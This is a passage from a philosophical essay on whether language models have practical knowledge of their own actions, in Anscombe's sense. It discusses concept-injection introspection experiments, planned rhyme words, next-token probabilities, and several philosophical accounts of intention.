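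They found one group of attention heads that affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer that affected which position it reported. They then combined the first group's activations from an injection at one word with the later heads' activations from an injection at another. The model mostly reported the word that matched the later heads' activations, so detecting a change can be separated from locating it.

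Zou and colleagues also tested whether an odd word could have the same effect as an injection. They replaced a word in the list with the word for the concept and injected nothing. The models located these replacements no more than 11% of the time. Random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns also failed, which counts against the models responding to any large disturbance but doesn't exclude a detector that responds only to some kinds. The task also doesn't require the model to know that it had an intention, since the model didn't intend the concept injected at the seventh word.

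Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that the location of an injection is easy to recover from a network's activations. They injected a pattern four times the usual size of the activations into one of nine sentences. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple probe could identify the sentence 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 90% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe identified the sentence 37% of the time.

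A network's architecture alone carries traces of earlier disturbances to later positions. Training adds the ability to use those traces in an answer. Rubin and colleagues point out that a model could learn to report such an obvious trace without any wider ability to inspect its own computation. They also found that changing the injection layer reduced the model's accuracy from 90% to 38%, so a poor result in one setting doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

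### What Claude's answer depends on

These criticisms weaken the claim that models can generally inspect their own states, but they weaken the experiment with the prefilled word less. Claude claimed "bread" after an injection of "bread" but not after an injection of some other concept. Neither a detector that registered only that something was unusual nor a tendency to agree with the question would explain this difference. So Opus 4.1's answer to "Did you mean to say that?" depends partly on the content of states computed before the word, even when the words stay the same.

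No one has proven that those states amount to an intention, or that Claude represents them as its own. A model could give the same answers by checking how well a word fits the states before it, as a network does whenever it predicts text, whoever wrote it. This check would still be useful, because it compares the word with a prediction the model actually made rather than one made up afterwards. But it would not be the second-order state that Singh and colleagues ask for.

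Such a check would also show how likely the model was to produce the words, not whether it did. As in the three-token example, the model would disown unlikely words it had written and claim likely ones that a developer had typed.

Whether Claude was observing its intention depends on what Lindsey changed. If the earlier state is only a sign of what Claude intended, Lindsey produced the sign without the intention, like the doctor who produces a tingle in a straight leg, and Claude's mistake shows that it relied on the sign. If the state *is* an intention, Lindsey gave Claude an intention to say "bread", and Claude was right to report that it had one. On either reading, Claude was wrong to think the word was there because of its intention, since Lindsey had typed the word himself and the injected state had no part in producing it.

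## Whether anything in the forward pass could be practical knowledge

Even if the pattern for "bread" was an intention to say "bread", Claude might still not have known what it was saying, because practical knowledge requires more than an intention. The agent also has to be doing the thing, and its knowledge has to help make the action what it is. Three things a network might compute before it writes could be candidates for practical knowledge: the probabilities of the next token, a representation of a word it will use later (such as "rabbit" at the end of a couplet), and a commitment to a topic before the answer begins.

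Philosophers have mostly asked whether language models have intentions, which is a slightly different question. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses his work on this, which looks for five features of human intentions. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the distant future, can leave details open, settle on one option among several, and shape later plans. The first feature separates intentions from beliefs. If the fridge is empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, whereas someone who intends there to be beer in it should buy some. Williams finds that some representations in language models have most of these features to some degree, but that they do worst at settling on one option. He draws heavily on Bratman rather than Anscombe, so applying her conditions to a forward pass takes some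 further argument.

### A prediction that makes itself true

The best case for counting next-token probabilities as practical knowledge comes from Velleman's early account, which treats an intention as an expectation that makes itself true. Suppose the file-renaming agent has written most of its command, and the network gives a probability of 0.999 to the token that completes the new file name. The software then writes that token because of its probability. If the network had given the same probability to a different token, the agent would have written a different name.

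The model's prediction makes itself true more directly than a person's expectation does. A person who expects to go for a walk still needs a motive to get up, and Velleman's explanation was that people want to know what they are doing. The model needs no such motive, because the sampling software automatically generates the next token from the prediction.

However, the prediction is self-fulfilling only about what the text will say. If the network gives a high probability to "passes" after "The test now", the agent will probably write that the test passes, but this doesn't affect whether the test passes. Langton's leaper, by contrast, was promised that confidence would get them across the chasm. So a model could at most know in this way what it is writing, not whether it is fixing the test.

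The network also computes next-token probabilities while it reads the user's request, but the software ignores them. A probability therefore produces a word only at a position where the software picks a token. The probabilities don't represent the word as something the model is doing rather than something the user is about to say. Williams makes a similar point about other representations, which may merely describe the text while the model is processing a prompt.

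Velleman also required the expectation to arise from a desire for it to come true. An expectation can make itself true without such a desire. A nervous speaker may stammer because they expect to, without intending to. Next-token probabilities also seem to make themselves true without such a desire.

A defender could appeal to Velleman's later work, in which the desire becomes an aim that the person need not be aware of. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model that is acting might benefit from keeping its output predictable, since this reduces sampling noise. That would be a little like Velleman's motive for doing what one expects. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 on web text. If there were only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.02 would mean that one of them had a probability of about 99.7%. But a network is also very certain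 when it continues memorised text, and nobody would explain this by an aim of doing what it expects.

### A probability has no way to be mistaken

The larger difficulty is that the prediction is too closely tied to the output to count as knowledge of it. Suppose the network gives "rename" a probability of 60%, "copy" 30% and "delete" 10%, and the software picks "copy". Neither has made a mistake, because the network gave "copy" a real chance and the software picked it as designed.

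If the software draws directly from the network's probabilities, they are the actual chances of each token being drawn. Over many draws, "copy" will come up about 30% of the time because the network gave it 30%. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance every day, by contrast, can turn out to be badly wrong over a year, because the rain doesn't depend on the forecast. Anscombe thought it made sense to speak of knowledge only where someone could merely think they knew, and a network whose probabilities set the chances can't be mistaken about them.

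The software's settings can change the chances, but this doesn't help. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores would give "rename" a 78% chance. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes a method in which the software picks each token so that the whole text encodes an unrelated one. It may have to pick the 42nd most probable token. The network's probabilities are then a poor guide to what comes next, but the mismatch isn't the model's mistake, so there is no reason for the model to go back and replace that token with the most probable one.

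Even if we count only the most likely token as the model's prediction, an unlikely token isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that gives the copying command a probability of 2% may simply copy files in one run out of fifty. If it had announced that it would rename the file, copying it would be a slip, but we would know that from the announcement, not from the probabilities.

Training complicates the comparison with the shopper and the detective. During pretraining, the text already exists, and the training program changes the network so that its probabilities fit the text better, as the detective corrects his list to fit the basket. When the model writes, the text depends on the probabilities, as the contents of the basket depend on the shopper's list. So the same kind of number can have either direction of fit. But the shopper also puts back the margarine when he finds it in his basket,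 and the probabilities don't correct the text in this way. Keshet distinguishes evaluating an output, which is possible for any prediction, from holding an agent to account for what it did. We can evaluate a probability as a prediction, but we can't hold it to account for a mistake in performance.

### A word planned in advance

The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a better candidate for practical knowledge. Suppressing them at the line break changed the last word of the next line and the words before it. The comparison introduced by "like" also disappeared, as one would expect if "like" was a means to ending on "rabbit". Similarly, a person who decides not to post a letter stops looking for a stamp.

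It is less clear that the features represent the word as something Claude is doing. They may only represent the word, as they would if Claude were reading about rabbits. A defender could reply that Claude doesn't also need a representation of itself. According to *What am I and What am I doing?*, Anscombe thought that people who say "I am casting my vote" are doing what they understand by "casting my vote" and can say so, without first picking out a person and then attributing voting to them. Even so, Claude would have to understand "ending the line with 'rabbit'" as a description of what it was doing.

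Williams's main doubt is whether Claude has committed to a word. At the line break, Claude represents "habit" as well as "rabbit", and both can affect the line. He says that if the model ran ten times, it might end the line with "rabbit" seven times and with another word the other three. A person can want both to have lunch with a friend and to leave town, but once they intend to do one, they have normally ruled out the other.

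Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people often keep a Plan B and may choose a way of carrying out Plan A partly because it leaves Plan B open, so Claude could be committed to one rhyme while another still has some influence. This is right about people, but they turn to Plan B when something is wrong with Plan A, whereas the software may pick "habit" when nothing prevents it from using "rabbit".

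A model may also have less reason than a person to settle early. As *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes, philosophers generally distinguish intentions from mere objectives by appealing to bounded rationality. People have limited time and attention, so it helps them to settle some things and stop reconsidering them. A network can keep two rhymes active until the wording excludes one. Once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", it can hardly end with "habit". It is then committed to "rabbit", but much of what commits it is the text already written.

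A planned word can at least conflict with what the model writes. If the software picks "dog" after "like a starving", the line doesn't rhyme, and the fault is in the writing rather than the plan. If Claude noticed and changed "dog" to "rabbit", it would be correcting its performance, as the shopper does. But it could also find the right word by rereading "grab it". To tell these apart, researchers could suppress "rabbit" at the line break and then insert "dog" as the ending. If Claude changed "dog" to "rabbit" less often than it did without the suppression, the correction would depend at least partly on the earlier plan.

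Nobody has yet shown that the model can report this plan. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that newer Claude models have some ability to recall earlier internal states, but did not ask them about rhymes they were planning.

### A topic chosen before answering

If a user asks Llama to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a decision to write about pizza would be closer to an ordinary intention than a planned word is. The decision would leave the wording open and could organize the whole answer, since Llama might mention Naples in order to explain what makes pizza interesting. But researchers have not shown that Llama makes such a decision before it starts answering.

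G. and Lindsey's evidence is that Llama keeps returning to the same topics, and becomes less certain when its answer opens with words about a different topic, even though Llama wrote those words in answer to another question. Strong preferences could explain the first result, and expectations about how an answer should begin could explain the second. Swapping the states Llama computed from the user's question changed its verdict about its answer, but may also have changed how it interpreted the question. None of these results isolates a state that makes Llama write about a particular topic, such as pizza. To do that, researchers would have to change that state alone and see whether Llama wrote about a different topic, such as soup.

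If they found one, an inserted opening about haggis would conflict with it, but Llama's response would still differ from that of a person who makes a mistake. Someone who meant to praise pizza but started on haggis could stop and say they had misspoken. When Llama reports that researchers inserted the opening, it is more like a shopper who finds that another customer has put margarine in his basket. He rightly denies responsibility for it, so it isn't a mistake in his shopping. To test for a mistake of Llama's own, researchers would need its own sampling to produce the wrong topic.

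### Predicting what a character will write

One objection applies to all three candidates. On the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed, a language model can produce the words of any character that its training data makes possible, and has no identity of its own. As G. and Lindsey explain it, chatbot training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, but the model has no special relation to it. The "rabbit" features would then belong to a prediction of what the Assistant will write. A novelist may know that her detective is about to open a safe, but she isn't the one opening it and doesn't know this in the way the detective would.

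The comparison fails for actions that consist in producing text. A novelist who writes a couplet for her detective has written a couplet, and she can know that she is writing it. It also fails when software carries out the text. If a character's words include a command to move a file and the harness runs it, the file really moves. Some of an actor's actions on stage are real in the same way, such as lighting a candle, while others, such as leaving the country, are only pretended. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes the related point that a model may infer the intentions of a text's likely author, and that these can then shape what the model writes much as an author's intentions shape the author's writing.

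The objection is stronger as a point about who has the knowledge. If the software let the model write the user's next message too, the model could plan a rhyme in that message. The planning state would cause the output in the same way, but it would be odd to say the Assistant knew what the user was doing.

G. and Lindsey think later training partly answers this. They propose that a model moves from simulating the Assistant towards what they call enaction, in which it treats its internal states as determining its output and its output as affecting what it receives next. In one experiment they told five models to answer as pirates, and each was more certain when continuing its own pirate text than when continuing any other model's. Llama was most certain when it both wrote and read as the ordinary Assistant.

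Practice could explain much of this. An actor who has played one part for years is also quickest with that part's lines. In OLMo 3 32B, the effect appeared in the Assistant's turn after training on example answers, and spread to other text after training on preferences between answers. Neither method requires the model to act and then face the results of its actions, as G. and Lindsey acknowledge with some surprise. So the results show that models treat the Assistant's words differently, but don't yet show that models treat those words as their own actions.

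The simulator view therefore doesn't rule out practical knowledge, but it leaves open whether the network or the character would have it. It may be the character, if the character is what acts.

### Causes that nobody understands

A state can also guide an action without anyone understanding the state. A skilled typist has learned patterns of finger movement, which psychologists call motor programs. These produce the typing and help guide it, but the typist can't describe them. The states in a forward pass might be motor programs for producing text.

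An example that Williams discusses illustrates this worry. Eric Todd and colleagues gave models pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", followed by a single word whose opposite the model had to supply. They extracted an activation pattern, called a function vector, that helped produce the right answers. When they added this pattern while a model processed the word "common" without any example pairs, the model answered "rare". The pattern is abstract and directs what the model does in many contexts. But it would be strange to say that the pattern knows it is giving an opposite, or that the model knows this just because it contains the pattern.

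Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation. This supports the view that "rabbit" features mean something, but a state can be meaningful without the agent understanding itself to be acting on it.

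How the state arose may also matter. Williams uses the heart as a comparison: it exists partly because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and on one view of functions, that makes pumping its function. A network trained only to predict existing text may have acquired a state because it helped with prediction, so guiding the model's own writing would be a side effect. If later training rewards what the model writes, it can strengthen the state because of what the state leads the model to do. The case for states whose function is to guide action is therefore stronger for agents trained this way. But the same case can be made for a motor program, so this doesn't answer the objection.

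The best reply is that someone can act on a motor program and still know what they are doing under another description. In Anscombe's example of the physiologist's device, people couldn't say how their arm was moving but knew what they were doing to the object. Similarly, a model might not know how it selects a rhyme but know that it is ending the line with "rabbit". Showing this would require evidence that the plan guides Claude's answers about the line as well as the line itself. Until someone finds that evidence, the objection still holds for the planned word, and even more clearly for the probabilities.

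### Looking for knowledge in a mechanism

Anscombe would have had a more basic objection to *Intention Collapse* (2026), which uses "intention" to mean the network's whole internal state just before it writes, and describes writing as reducing this rich state to a single text. That definition may be useful to an engineer, but *What am I and What am I doing?* interprets Anscombe as concluding that intentions are not psychological states or occurrences at all. If that is right, no one will find an intention by searching the activations, however good their instruments are.

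On this reading, practical knowledge is the exercise of a capacity. Suppose a woman goes to the library to vote because she thinks that today is Thursday and that people can vote there on Thursdays. If she is right on both points, she is voting intentionally and knows it without observation. The explanation includes what she thinks, what she does and her competence in such matters, but no separate event in which she comes to know that she is voting.

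The way language models work provides a good argument for this view. Take two runs of the same model with identical activations at the line break. In one, the software's later picks lead to "rabbit", and in the other they lead to "habit". The model can have known that it was writing a line ending in "rabbit" only in the first run. The state at the line break was the same in both runs, so it can't be that knowledge by itself. Frost (2020), in *A metaphysics for practical knowledge*, argues that practical knowledge, as Anscombe understood it, is not independent of what the agent actually does. Chen would disagree, because he thinks an agent can have practical knowledge even when the action fails. But his view would cover the second run only if that run were a failure to write "rabbit", and it isn't one if the model had not settled on a rhyme.

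The length of an action raises a similar problem. Frey (2023) argues that an agent's practical self-knowledge typically both brings about an intentional action and makes it what it is. If the knowledge makes the action what it is, it presumably has to last as long as the action does, but a single forward pass contributes only one token.

Friedman and Duede arrive at a related conclusion without relying on Anscombe. They doubt that researchers can identify beliefs or intentions by matching a state inside a model to a list of features. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits pointed out that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One has to see what birds do before asking how feathers help. They recommend changing a language model's instructions, conversation and available tools, and watching what it does.

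Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, distinguishes "deep" theories, on which beliefs and desires are internal states, from "shallow" theories, on which they are patterns in what a whole system is disposed to do. He adopts a shallow theory, partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt, but still concludes that they have a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. He was writing about chatbots, whose behaviour consists of replies. An agent that edits files and runs tests has many more ways to show what it is trying to do.

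Activations may still be relevant, because they may enable the agent to have practical knowledge, as brain states enable the postcard writer to know what they are writing. Damage to the right part of the brain could remove that knowledge, but it wouldn't follow that the damaged tissue itself had known anything. On this view, the knowledge belongs to the agent over the whole course of the action, and experiments on activations help to show whether the agent's answers about what it is doing depend on what is producing the action. Anscombe needs an answer to that question too, since leaves that merely had thoughts while the wind carried them would not be acting.

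Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to check the agent's order of means and ends from its behaviour. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about a result if some other action would have been just as good, provided it was guaranteed to bring about the same result. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway. Suppose the file-renaming agent learns that the test will load the file under its old name. If it then leaves the file alone, this supports the claim that it was going to rename the file to make the test load it. This criterion also excludes side effects. Renaming the file would break a second program, but the agent would have no less reason to rename the file if that program were going to break anyway.

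Spreading the knowledge over time makes it easier to find an order of means and ends, but harder to show that the agent doesn't get that knowledge by observation. An agent working through a long task has its request, plan and earlier commands in its context window, and if it says what it is doing only by consulting them, it is relying on a record. The most promising cases are therefore in the middle of an action, before any record is complete, as when an agent renaming a file has written only the old name but already represents the new one.

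### Verdicts on the different accounts

The table shows how each account applies to the three candidates on current evidence. "Unproven" means that researchers have not yet isolated a state that could meet the conditions.

| Account | Next-token probabilities | Planned word | Commitment to a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe, formal reading | No | Not by itself, but it may enable the agent's knowledge | Unproven, and at most an enabling condition |
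| Schwenkler | No | It meets the causal condition, but not yet the one about mistakes | Unproven |
| Velleman | No, though they make themselves true | No sign of the required desire | Unproven |
| Setiya | No | Only if it is a partial belief about the line | Unproven |
| Paul | No | Perhaps the intention, but not the inference from it | Unproven |
| Campbell | No | Perhaps, if it is an intention | Unproven |

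Setiya's account excludes the probabilities because they come true through the sampling software rather than through know-how. Claude does seem to know how to rhyme, in that it can do so reliably, but the "rabbit" features would also have to involve a belief about what it is writing. Friedman and Duede discuss a proposal that beliefs should be accurate, fit together, work across different subjects and guide behaviour. The features guide behaviour, but if "rabbit" and "habit" were both full beliefs about how the line would end, they would contradict each other. Setiya could treat them as partial beliefs, as he does the belief of the patient who isn't sure that their fist is closing. The model would then be more confident of "rabbit" than it would otherwise be, without being certain.

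On Paul's account, an agent infers what it is doing from its intention, and a model's planned word could be that intention. The experiment with "bread" suggests that a newer Claude model can use an earlier state when it judges its own output, but not that it infers what it is doing from an intention. Even if it did, Paul would call the result speculative knowledge, so a model could satisfy her account without having practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense.

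The planned word is most likely to count as practical knowledge on Campbell's account, which requires an intention but not a belief. The account also requires that the agent be able to use the fact that it is doing something as a reason for something else. Claude chose "like" because of where the line was going, which resembles using that fact as a reason. Whether it is more than a resemblance depends on whether Claude could use the same fact for other purposes, such as telling a user who asked halfway through the line that it was about to mention a rabbit.
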